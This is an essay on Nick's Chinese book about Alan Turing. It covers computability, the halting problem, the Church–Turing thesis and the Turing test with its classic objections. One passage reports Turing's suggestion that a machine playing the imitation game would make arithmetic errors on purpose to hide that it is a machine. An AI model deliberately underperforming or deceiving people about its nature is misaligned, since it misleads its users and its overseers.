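# Nick's "Understanding Turing" (理解图灵): computation, the Turing test and Turing's place in AI

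## Nick, his book and how it was received

*Understanding Turing* (理解图灵) is a Chinese book about the British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954). In the 1930s Turing worked out what a computing machine could and could not do, and in 1950 he proposed what is now called the Turing test to replace the question of whether machines can think. The book's author publishes under the single name Nick (尼克). Posts & Telecom Press in Beijing published it in 2024, and some listings use the English title *Turing Understood*.

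Nick, whose full name is Zhang Xiaodong (张晓东), was born in 1963. He worked in the computer industry and then in investment before turning to the history of computing. He graduated from Tianjin University in 1985, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 1988 and from the University of Massachusetts at Amherst in 1992. He worked at Harvard and at Hewlett-Packard, and moved to Silicon Valley in the mid-1990s. From 2010 he invested in internet and AI start-ups, and he has been a partner in venture capital firms. In 2016 he founded the Wuzhen Institute in Wuzhen, a town near Shanghai, and he now chairs it.

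He also did some research. In 1992 he gave a paper at a workshop on physics and computation about how hard it is to train a neural network on an idealised machine that handles real numbers exactly. Most of his later writing is for a wider public. In 2014 he published a book of philosophy, 哲学评书, whose title borrows the name of a Chinese form of oral storytelling. He became well known with *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能简史), published in 2017. The newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* named it one of its ten best books of that year, and it was a Wenjin Book Award recommendation in 2018. Nick won the Wu Wenjun Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Award, also in 2018. A second edition of the history came out in 2021 and a third in 2026.

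Besides books, Nick writes long historical essays for the journal 数学文化 (*Mathematical Culture*). In *计算复杂性 50 年* ("Fifty years of computational complexity"; Nick, 2022), he traces the study of how much time and memory a computation needs. He dates the field from a 1971 paper by Stephen Cook, but also discusses earlier work that Alan Cobham, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1964 and 1965, and tries to work out what the field owes to the logician Hao Wang, Cook's supervisor. The essay marked fifty years since Cook's paper and a hundred since Wang's birth. It is typical of Nick's work in explaining technical ideas through the people who had them and the people who taught them.

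A year later, Nick (2023) treated Turing in the same way in *为什么是图灵？* ("Why Turing?"), which set out to explain how the theory of computation began. The physicist Richard Feynman called calculus the language of God. Nick writes that if the first Industrial Revolution is labelled Newton's, and the present one runs on information and computation, then God's language ought by now to be the Turing machine, the imaginary computing device that Turing described in 1936. At the very least, he adds, Turing has replaced James Watt on the fifty-pound note. This opening is showy, but the history that follows is more careful. Nick cites the original papers in footnotes and occasionally admits that two accounts may not match.

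Nick's purpose is clearest in *What Is Computation?*, a paper he published in the *Journal of Computer Science and Technology* in 2026. He calls the theory of computation the general education of a new age, and thinks schools and universities could well teach an introductory course in it, as they do in mathematics and physics. He agrees with Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who has pleaded with philosophers to learn some of it. Nick's reason is that the theory sets limits on our thinking about almost any question, which some people work within as engineers and others test to see whether they hold. This explains much of why an investor would write a book about a mathematician of the 1930s, though the explanation comes from the paper and not the book.

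In the 2026 paper, Nick also asks why Turing's description of computing became the standard one, when several other people, including the logicians Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel and Emil Post, gave exact descriptions at about the same time. He had already raised this question in the title of his 2023 essay. Since he wrote about it both before and after the book, the book probably covers it too. It is uncertain whether the essay became one of the chapters, so its claims are safest attributed to the essay rather than to the book.

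### Reception

*Understanding Turing* has had little attention in print and seems to have drawn no prominent reviews. Nick received all the honours listed above in 2017 and 2018, years before the book existed.

The most visible public notice of the book is an advertisement. *I Understand Turing, Yet Turing Does Not Understand Me*, a post by Tencent Cloud Developer, the developer community of the Chinese technology company Tencent, offered readers the chance to win a free copy by commenting with their impressions of Turing. The community ran the offer with the publishing brand Turing Education. The *Alan Turing* page on besthub.dev, an index of technical articles, dates the post to 7 June 2024, the 70th anniversary of Turing's death.

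Judging by the summary in circulation, the post is an essay on Turing himself. Its writer admires him as a solitary prophet, then dwells on the internet, leaks of private data and biased algorithms, which Turing could not have foreseen. The post mentions the book only at the end, as the prize. It shows that the book was on offer by June 2024 and that its promoters tied it to the anniversary, but it provides no evidence about the book's quality.

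The 2026 paper is slightly better evidence that specialists find the theme worth their time, since a computer science journal published it at 22 pages. But Nick wrote it himself, returning to his own subject, so it hardly counts as a response to the book.

### Turing's career, as Nick tells it

Nick's 2023 essay includes a short biography of Turing. After his degree at Cambridge, Turing spent a year as a research fellow of King's College, then went to the United States for a doctorate under Church at Princeton. Nick remarks that this move went against the usual flow of talent at the time and the snobbery associated with it. Soon after Turing returned home, the military called him up to work on codes. Papers declassified since then show how much he did to break German codes.

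Bowen's biographical overview, *Alan Turing*, repeats an estimate that the computing devices Turing influenced shortened the war by up to two years. The estimate can't be tested, so it is best taken as a sign of how highly historians regard the work.

After the war Turing went to Manchester. The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950* places him in the university's Computing Laboratory, where engineers had built the first stored-program digital computer, a machine that keeps its instructions in memory along with its data. A court convicted him in 1952 over a relationship with a man, and he died on 7 June 1954, aged 41. Nick says only that Turing suffered injustice for his sexuality. On the cause of death, he repeats what Turing's student Robin Gandy once said with some heat, that certain things are too deep and too private to pry into.

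Nick's emphasis on number theory is more distinctive. He writes that Turing's interests at Cambridge were number theory and quantum mechanics, neither of which leads obviously to an imaginary computer. Nick finds the link in the obituary that Gandy wrote for *Nature* in 1954. According to Gandy, Turing spent part of his first year as a fellow on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where the function equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of one important kind lie on a single line, and much about the distribution of prime numbers depends on it. Turing suspected that the hypothesis was false. To refute it, he needed to find one zero off the line, which required a great deal of calculation, so he thought of building a machine. Nick concludes from this that the Turing machine was a by-product of work on the Riemann hypothesis.

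That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Nick points out that the first machine Turing designed for the zeta function was an analogue device, which would have found approximate values by physical means, and he does not know whether it was the machine Gandy had in mind. An analogue machine for a single function is very different from a device that can in principle carry out any calculation. Nick also describes a more direct route to the 1936 paper. In the spring of 1935, Turing attended lectures on the foundations of mathematics by the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman, and their discussions led him to ask what a mechanical procedure is. The zeta function may well have led Turing to think about machines, but the problem that his 1936 machine solved came from Newman's lectures.

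Turing's interest in primes did last, and Nick's account of it is better supported. War work delayed publication of Turing's method for calculating the zeta function until 1943. In 1949 and 1950 he wrote two programs for the Manchester Mark I, one of the earliest computers in Britain. One searched for new Mersenne primes, which are primes one less than a power of two. It confirmed the known ones and found no others. The second searched the zeros of the zeta function for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and also found none. He published those results in 1953, a year before he died. Nick traces every present-day algorithm for computing the zeros back to Turing's, which is probably too generous, but it does explain why some mathematicians regard Turing as a pioneer of number theory by computer. Nick writes that Gödel began and ended in logic, whereas Turing started from number theory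 and finished at computation.

### The three works

In his 2023 essay, Nick lists the three works by Turing that he considers most important: the 1936 paper on computable numbers, the 1950 paper on machine intelligence and the 1952 paper on biological form. He numbers them one to three, but this is also their chronological order, so the numbering alone does not establish a ranking. The list includes none of Turing's number theory. It favours published theory over practical work, so the codebreaking, for which many people know Turing best, appears only in the account of his life.

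The 1952 paper, "The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis", is unlike the others. It is about morphogenesis, the growth of form in living things. An embryo starts out as a nearly uniform ball of cells, yet it develops spots, stripes or limbs in particular places. Turing supposed that chemicals react with one another in the tissue while spreading through it. He showed mathematically that this spreading can create a pattern, even though spreading normally evens things out, as it does with ink in water.

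The simplest case needs two substances. The first boosts production of both itself and the second. The second suppresses the first and spreads faster. If a little too much of the first builds up somewhere by chance, it keeps increasing there, but it also produces more of the second, which spreads ahead of it into the surrounding tissue and stops the first from building up there. This leaves a peak surrounded by a bare zone, beyond which another peak can form. Repeated across a skin, this gives something like a spotted coat. The spacing of the spots follows from the rates at which the substances react and spread, not from a plan already in the tissue.

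In *涂林本事*, an essay translated into Chinese, the British mathematician S. Barry Cooper presents this theory as part of Turing's late thinking about the physical world and how patterns emerge in it. Nick includes the paper because, he says, it has lately received more and more attention from complexity researchers, who study how large-scale order arises from simple local rules. He gives it one sentence, and it plays no part in his story of computation.

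The 1950 paper matters more to that story. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator sends written questions to hidden players. The paper appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* and, according to the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, has become one of the most cited in philosophy. In Nick's phrase, it drew the boundaries of artificial intelligence, a large claim for a paper published before the field had a name.

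Nick gives his highest praise, though, to Turing's 1936 paper, which described the device that Church later called the Turing machine. He considers the paper the foundation of computer science and a classic that cannot be overrated. Others rate its influence almost as highly. Bowen thinks it gives Turing a rightful claim to be called the father of modern computing, and Cooper notes that John von Neumann, a mathematician who played a leading part in building actual computers, credited Turing with the idea.

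## The Turing machine and the Church–Turing thesis

### The decision problem

By the 1920s logicians had a formal language for mathematics, now called first-order logic, with symbols for words such as "not", "if", "every" and "some". A statement in this language is provable if it follows step by step from fixed axioms under fixed rules. The decision problem is to find a mechanical procedure that takes any statement and determines, in a finite number of steps, whether it is provable. In 1928 the German mathematician David Hilbert and his assistant Wilhelm Ackermann called this the main problem of mathematical logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997).

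They expected a solution, and they had some reason to. For a statement built only from simple sentences joined by words such as "and" and "not", a truth table lists every combination of true and false for those sentences and shows whether the whole statement is always true. Logicians also had a procedure for statements that used only single properties, such as "x is even", and no relations, such as "x is less than y".

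Solving the decision problem required only one procedure that worked. Proving that it had no solution was harder, because that meant ruling out every possible procedure. A mechanical procedure was usually described as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. This description was too loose for a proof, because insight and ingenuity had no mathematical definition. Church and Turing each found an exact definition to replace it, and in 1936 each showed that the decision problem has no solution.

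Nick writes that Newman heard Hilbert speak about the decision problem at a congress in Bologna in 1928, became interested in logic through Gödel's results, and passed the problem on to Turing in his 1935 lectures. Nick also writes, mistakenly, that Gödel settled the problem in the negative two years after Bologna. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. The theorem leaves open whether a mechanical procedure could sort the provable statements from the rest. Nick probably confused two of Hilbert's questions, since a page later he correctly describes Church and Turing working on the decision problem in 1936.

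### The machine

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) based his machine on a person doing calculations on paper, which was then the job of a "computer". He replaced the paper with an endless tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite list. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states, which are its only memory apart from the tape. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules specifies what to write on the square, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next.

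A Turing machine can add 1 to a binary number using three rules. It starts on the rightmost digit, in a state we can call "carry".

| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary. The machine scans the last digit, a 1, so it writes 0 and moves left, leaving 1010. The next digit is also a 1, so the same rule applies, leaving 1000. Now the machine scans a 0, so it writes 1 and stops. The tape holds 1100, which is twelve. This example doesn't use the rule for a blank square, which is needed for numbers such as 111, where the carry runs past the leftmost digit and the answer needs an extra digit.

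Nick's own example is 5 × 3 = 15. In binary this is 101 × 11, and he writes the whole calculation on the tape as 101\*11=101+1010=1111. A child would put the two partial results, 101 and 1010, one below the other and add them. On the tape they stand in a row. This illustrates a point Turing made, that the two dimensions of a sheet of paper are convenient for arithmetic but never essential. (Nick gives \* and = as the extra symbols his machine may use, though his tape has a plus sign on it too.)

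Unlike both examples, Turing's machines are meant to run forever. They start on a blank tape and print the digits of an infinite binary fraction. His first example has four states and prints 010101..., the binary digits of one third. He defined a number as computable if some machine prints its digits this way. π and e are computable, but most real numbers aren't, because there are only as many machines as whole numbers, and Georg Cantor had proved in the 1870s that there are far more real numbers than whole numbers.

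### The universal machine

A table of rules is a finite text, so it can be written on a tape, and Turing devised a code for doing so. The rule "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to state 2" becomes DADDCRDAA. A D followed by As gives the number of a state, a D followed by Cs gives a symbol (with D alone for a blank), and R stands for a move to the right. Replacing each letter with a digit turns the rule into 313325311. The full table for the machine that prints 010101 becomes a number of 47 digits.

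He then described a universal machine, which takes the coded description of any machine M and prints what M would print. It keeps a record of M's tape, with M's current state marked beside the square that M is scanning. To work out M's next step, it searches the description for the rule that fits that state and the symbol on that square, then writes a new copy of the record with the change made. It repeats this for as long as M would run, printing each digit that M would have printed. The universal machine can do a different job without any change to its own table of rules if it is given a different description on its tape.

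The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a bare-bones logical model of almost every modern digital computer. Its influence on the engineers who built the first ones is less clear. Corry, in *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*, calls the connection "purported". The economist Zhu Jiaming (2026), in *AI歷史的重要里程碑* ("Milestones in the history of AI"), names the Dutch pioneer Willem van der Poel as one of the few early designers who really used Turing's idea. The mathematician Andrew Booker writes in *Turing and the Primes* that Turing's own 1946 plan for a computer drew on both the 1936 paper and his wartime experience. Booker doubts that anyone can say who first thought of storing a program in memory.

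### What no machine can decide

The best-known limit on Turing machines is that none can tell, for every machine M and every starting tape, whether M eventually stops. Suppose a machine H could do this. We could then build a machine C that takes the description of a machine M and uses H to find out whether M stops when started with that description on its tape. If M stops, C goes into an endless loop; otherwise, C stops.

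If C stops when run on its own description, H must have predicted that it wouldn't. If C runs for ever, H must have predicted that it would stop. H is wrong in both cases, so no such machine can exist.

This is called a diagonal argument because it can be pictured using the diagonal of a grid with a row for every machine and a column for every machine's description. Each cell records whether the row's machine stops on the column's description. C does the opposite of what the diagonal records, so its row differs from every row in the grid in at least one place. This contradicts the assumption that the grid has a row for every machine.

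Zhu credits the halting problem to section 8 of the 1936 paper, as many people do, though that wording came later. In the paper, a machine that stops has failed, because it was meant to keep printing digits. Turing asked which machines are "circle-free", meaning they print 0s and 1s forever. He supposed there was a test for this, and used it to build a machine that goes through the whole numbers in order and tests whether each is the code of a circle-free machine. For the nth number that passes, it prints the nth digit of the corresponding machine's output.

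Eventually this machine reaches its own number. It should pass the test, because every test ends and every machine that passes delivers its digit. But then it has to work out the next digit of its own output, and its only instruction for that digit is to work it out. It gets stuck there forever, so it isn't circle-free, and the test can't exist. Turing knew a more direct proof, but he worried that it would leave readers with a feeling that "there must be something wrong".

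Turing resolved the decision problem in two more steps. He first showed that a machine able to tell whether any given machine ever prints a 0 could be used to build the impossible test, so no such machine exists either. Then, for each machine, he wrote a statement of first-order logic that is provable exactly when that machine ever prints a 0. A procedure for deciding provability could therefore be used to tell whether any machine ever prints a 0, so there is no such procedure.

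Church reached the same result a few months earlier in a different way. Nick recounts that Newman had already seen Turing's draft when Church's two-page note arrived, and that Turing was disappointed and a little anxious. Turing wrote to his mother that Newman thought the paper worth publishing anyway, because the method was different. Nick thinks the delay helped Turing, who studied Church's system and added an appendix sketching a proof that their definitions of computing agree. *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky* (2020) dates the appendix to 28 August 1936. In Nick's view, the appendix gave everyone confidence.

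### Nick's case for the thesis

Turing proved that no Turing machine can solve the decision problem. To conclude that no mechanical procedure can solve it, we also need the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute whatever a mechanical procedure can.

Nick's main evidence is that several very different definitions of computing yield the same functions. General recursive functions come from equations that define each value in terms of others. In Church's lambda calculus, computing means repeatedly substituting expressions into one another. Post's systems rewrite strings of symbols by fixed rules. Each of these can provably imitate a Turing machine, and vice versa. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) describes how this was proved for general recursive functions and the lambda calculus. Church's student Stephen Kleene proved in 1936 that the lambda calculus can define every general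 recursive function. A year later Turing proved that a Turing machine can compute whatever the lambda calculus can define, and that whatever a Turing machine computes is general recursive.

Nick uses the word "thesis" only for the step from these known systems to every possible one. No proof can cover devices that nobody has described yet, so he regards the thesis as a pragmatic consensus, not a theorem or a law of physics. For readers outside mathematics, he offers what he calls a sociological standard, that the thesis must be reliable because all the mechanisms the cleverest people came up with are equivalent.

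I think this is weaker than it sounds, and Nick gives the reason himself. Church, Post and Turing were all trying to describe a person calculating by rule. Their agreement is good evidence that they described this correctly, but weaker evidence about devices that work on other principles. The agreement also did not persuade everyone at the time. Church wrote in a letter of November 1935 that Gödel had regarded his proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gödel seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's version.

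Turing, unlike Church, based his argument on the person doing the calculating. People can take in only a few symbols at a glance, so nobody can tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting. There can be only finitely many different symbols, because with infinitely many some would be too alike to tell apart, and Turing thought the same was true of states of mind. At each step the person changes one symbol or shifts attention a limited distance. If all this is right, a Turing machine can copy the person step by step. Turing admitted that such arguments are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", but I think this one is the best support for the thesis and a better answer to Nick's question "Why Turing?" than the list of equivalences.

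It also limits what the thesis covers. Nick gives several versions, the boldest of which equates human intelligence with a Turing machine. The mildest, in his view, is that all computing devices are equivalent to Turing machines. Few people would disagree if he means the devices we know of, but *Quantum Computation* treats the claim about any possible machine as a stronger one, which depends on what physical systems can do. Nick holds, following Gödel, that even if some natural process were more powerful than a Turing machine, the Turing machine would still be the most powerful mechanical device. This protects the claim about people following rules, but the claim about all devices could still be false, because engineers might be able to build a computer that uses the natural process.

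#### Limits and axioms

Some people complain that mathematics has definitions and theorems but no theses. Nick replies that the definition of a limit is really a thesis. By that definition, f(x) approaches L as x approaches a if for every positive number ε there is a positive number δ such that f(x) is within ε of L whenever x is within δ of a but not equal to a. For example, 2x approaches 6 as x approaches 3, because we can always take δ to be half of ε. The definition replaced vague talk of quantities getting closer and closer, and nobody can prove that it captures what that talk meant. Nick says we could call it the "Cauchy–Weierstrass thesis", and that we call it a definition only because it suits our intuition so well.

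He is right that neither claim can be proved outright, because one side of each comparison is informal. But a conflict with intuition would affect the two claims differently. Karl Weierstrass described a curve that is continuous everywhere but has no direction at any point. Mathematicians found this shocking but kept the definition of continuity. If someone found a procedure that a clerk could follow to solve the decision problem, however, the Church–Turing thesis would be false.

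Post saw this in 1936. Church had presented his proposal as a definition, and Post objected that this "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". *Proof of Church's Thesis* (2012) interprets him as saying that the thesis is a natural law about what people can calculate, and that new evidence could refute it. I find that more helpful than Nick's "consensus", which describes how people feel about the thesis but not what would make it wrong.

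Gödel hoped that someone would find axioms for computing from which the thesis would follow. Nick reports that the logicians Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich attempted this in 2008, but he doubts that it can settle the matter. He argues that axioms also need intuitive agreement, and that a proof from axioms less obvious than the Turing machine is pointless. Even Euclid's axioms, accepted for two thousand years, turned out to be open to change.

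*Proof of Church's Thesis* is an example of what worries Nick. It derives the thesis from the assumption that our ability to calculate is that of a finite universal Turing machine, and anyone who doubts the thesis will doubt the assumption. But the objection is weaker against Turing's claims about symbols and attention, which are easier to judge one at a time than the thesis is as a whole. A sceptic who accepts that the thesis follows from them has to say which of them is false. Similarly, Euclid's theorems still follow from his axioms, and geometers learned a great deal by finding out which axiom they could change. So Nick is probably right that axioms can't end the argument, but they can make it much more precise.

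### The strong thesis

The ordinary thesis does not address how long a computation takes. The strong Church–Turing thesis adds that all computing devices can imitate one another with at most a polynomial increase in time. If one device needs n steps, another needs no more than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For a calculation of 100 steps, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ, which grows exponentially, is a number with 31 digits.

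Nick reports two challenges to this. The first comes from Peter Shor's algorithm, which would let a quantum computer find the prime factors of a number in polynomial time. No known algorithm does this on an ordinary computer. Nick says the challenge will succeed if somebody proves that none exists, and he is right to make this conditional. As Booker points out, the security of much internet traffic rests on factoring being hard, and nobody has proved that it is. Because anyone can check a set of factors by multiplying them, a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve. Whether P equals NP is still an open question. The ordinary thesis is unaffected either way, since a Turing machine can imitate a quantum computer given enough time.

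The other challenge doesn't involve quantum mechanics. According to Nick, the computer scientist Andrew Yao pointed out in 2003 that there may be no polynomial-time solution to the N-body problem, which is to predict how a number of bodies will move under one another's gravity. If a Turing machine can't compute their motion in polynomial time, then an ordinary physical system, simply by moving, might be doing something that the strong thesis rules out. This is only a possibility so far. For the bodies to count as a computer, someone would also have to set their starting positions and read off the result accurately enough, which would itself take time and resources.

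### Turing and the Riemann hypothesis

The dates count against Nick's claim that the Turing machine was a by-product of work on the Riemann hypothesis. Booker dates the analogue machine that Turing designed for the zeta function, a system of gears, to 1939, three years after the paper on computable numbers. *Turing and computations in pure maths* (Odlyzko, 2013) also places it in the late 1930s. If Gandy meant this machine in his obituary of Turing, it came too late to inspire the Turing machine. Gandy might have meant some earlier plan, but Nick offers no evidence of one.

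*The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* gives the decision problem as the inspiration, which fits with Newman's lectures. It also lists normal numbers, whose digits all appear equally often in the long run, as an ingredient. So Nick may be right that number theory played a part, even if he has picked the wrong topic within it.

Turing had cut most of the gears when the war interrupted him. By the time he returned to the problem in June 1950, digital computers had made the gears obsolete, and he wanted the Manchester machine to test the hypothesis without any human help. Nick cites Booker to support Turing's standing as a pioneer. Booker does see the beginnings of number theory by computer in this work, but he calls Turing's efforts modest and warns against overstating their influence. He adds that the search for large primes was Newman's idea, partly to publicize the computer.

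Turing's suspicion about the Riemann hypothesis was wrong. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

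None of this conflicts with what Turing proved in 1936. A machine can check a finished proof, and it can also search for proofs. Turing described a machine that would eventually find every provable statement of first-order logic by trying all possible proofs in order. But if a statement has no proof, the search for one never ends, and no general procedure can determine in advance which statements have no proof.

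## The 1950 paper and the Turing test

In his essay's short biography of Turing, Nick says in one line that the 1950 paper drew the boundaries of artificial intelligence. He doesn't explain there where those boundaries lie or what he thinks of the test. But Turing did set limits in the paper that people still argue about. The only machines he allowed in the test were digital computers, and he judged them by their written answers rather than by what they might feel.

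### From a question to a game

Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game instead of starting with definitions of "machine" and "think". If the definitions followed ordinary usage, the answer would depend on how most people use the words, and an opinion poll could settle it, which Turing thought absurd.

The imitation game has three players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who sits in another room and knows the other two only as X and Y. C puts written questions to both and must work out which is the woman. The man tries to make C guess wrong, while the woman tries to help C. If C asks about hair, the man can invent a hairstyle. The woman can say that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help, because the man can say the same.

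A machine then takes the man's place. Turing replaces the original question with whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. The machine therefore has to cause only as many mistakes as a man does when he pretends to be a woman, and doesn't have to fool everyone.

Because the players only exchange text, a machine doesn't need a face or voice, and the interrogator can still raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample questions, the player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a chess problem, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764. It answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't point out the error, but later in the paper he says a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

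Turing also admits that the game may be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would soon fail because he would be too slow at sums. Similarly, a machine might think so differently from us that it couldn't pass for human. He calls this objection "a very strong one", but it only affects what we can conclude when a machine fails.

The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, infers that Turing was not defining thinking. Success in the game may be enough to show that something thinks, but a thing could think without succeeding. Deng and Zhang, in *The Possibility of Machine Intelligence*, go further, claiming that Turing never said passing the test would mean a machine was intelligent. That seems too strong, because Turing called the game a criterion for "thinking", and a criterion with no bearing on thinking would be pointless.

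Turing next had to say which machines could play. He wanted to allow every kind of engineering, including machines whose builders could not explain how they worked, a description that fits today's language models fairly well. He also wanted to exclude people, but these aims conflict because biologists might one day grow a person from a single skin cell, and we would not call that building a thinking machine. So he admitted only digital computers. He argued that this restriction excludes less than it seems to, because a universal machine with enough memory and speed can imitate any other machine that moves between separate, definite states.

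### A woman or a human being?

Taken literally, Turing's question has the machine playing A, who must pass for a woman. Some scholars think he meant this. Copeland disagrees, citing Turing's own words. Later in the paper, Turing restates the game with "the part of B being taken by a man", which makes little sense if the machine is competing with a woman to seem female. In a 1951 lecture he asked whether a computer could "imitate a brain", and in a 1952 radio discussion he said that the machine had to pretend to be a man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reaches the same conclusion as Copeland, and adds that making the machine imitate a woman would probably not improve the test.

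This evidence is convincing, but it doesn't make the first game irrelevant. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, called that game a red herring. Copeland replies that it is part of the scoring, because the machine has to fool interrogators as often as they misidentify the man and the woman. Most later testers have ignored this and compared their machines' results with chance.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts three versions of the game in Turing's work. The earliest, from 1948, is limited to chess. The 1950 version has two simultaneous conversations. In the 1952 radio discussion, a jury questions one hidden player at a time, either a computer or a person.

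### The forecast

Turing predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (about 125 megabytes) to play the game so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. The Manchester computer he was using held about 165,000 binary digits.

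If interrogators are right at most 70 per cent of the time, the machine fools them in at least 30 per cent of games. An interrogator who guessed at random would be wrong in half. The forecast therefore describes a machine that interrogators can still detect fairly often. It is not the pass mark for the test, as *Who are you?* (2026) also notes. In 1952 Turing said it would be at least 100 years before a machine could pass with no restriction on the questions, so he evidently expected machines to reach the 1950 figure decades before they could pass the test.

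The organisers of a 2014 event confused the two when they announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test after fooling 33 per cent of the judges. Its designers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its poor answers.

Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This prediction came closer to the truth than his first. By 2000 many educated people did talk about machine intelligence, but the programs entered in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, were still easy to tell from humans.

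### Two objections that Turing answered

Turing replied to nine objections, including a mathematical one based on Gödel's theorem. Two of the others have most influenced later arguments about the test.

The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson raised the objection from consciousness in a 1949 lecture. He said that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine. The same is true of other people, but we don't conclude that they have no thoughts, because we follow what Turing called a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

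He then imagined an oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet. The examiner asks why the poem compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. The machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as an easy trick.

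This reply works against anyone who demands certainty about machines but not about people, but it is weaker against a more moderate critic. We know that other people have brains and bodies like ours, which gives us a reason, independent of anything they say, to think they have feelings. We wouldn't have that reason for a computer that talked equally well. Turing didn't claim to have explained consciousness, and he thought we could answer his question about the game without explaining it.

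The other objection comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She said it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to do. Turing agreed that she had no evidence of anything more. But the Engine was a universal machine, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that did originate things.

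Turing also answered a variant of Lovelace's remark, the claim that a machine can never surprise us. He said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He blamed the claim on a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. If that were true, a machine that only worked out consequences could add nothing, but much of what we call discovery is working out consequences.

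Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues call this reply superficial because a program can surprise a careless author without originating anything, and they are right about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a better answer, which is that people originate something whenever they produce a new sentence that suits the conversation, and the imitation game tests for this. Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude, makes Lovelace's view harder to defend, although a critic could still credit all the originality to Alpöge.

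### Searle's room and Block's machine

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which readers of Chinese take for sensible answers. He does everything a computer running a program does, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. The setting resembles Turing's explanation of a digital computer, in which a person with plenty of paper follows rules from a book.

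The best reply is that the man is only one part of the system. He does the job of a computer's control unit, and nobody expects a control unit to understand Chinese. If anything understands, it is the whole system, including the rules and the records he keeps. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But the memorised program might then understand Chinese even though the man running it did not, just as he can be unaware of much else his brain does.

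Our intuition about such a room is also hard to trust. The physicist Frank Tipler estimated that a person carrying out a program of this kind by hand, at the speed of a brain, would have to consult and reshelve more than 100 million books in 100 seconds. The systems reply shows that we can't infer that nothing there understands Chinese just because the man doesn't, but it doesn't prove that the room understands it.

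Ned Block's 1981 objection targets the test more directly. An interrogator can type only finitely many things in a conversation of limited length, so programmers could in theory store a sensible reply for every point the conversation might reach. The machine would then pass by looking up its answers, although Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had made the same point in 1956.

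Copeland replies that Block's machine refutes a definition of thinking, which would have to hold in every possible world, but Turing needed only a test that works in ours. Drew McDermott calculated that a table for 50 exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody will build one. This is a good answer to Block's machine, but it doesn't rule out other ways of faking intelligence that need far less memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we might be able to build some of these.

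### Tests of language models

Language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of human writing. They are far too small to hold a table like Block's, and they have done much better at the imitation game than earlier programs. Jones and Bergen (2026) tested several of them in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, and each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The results cover 1,023 games.

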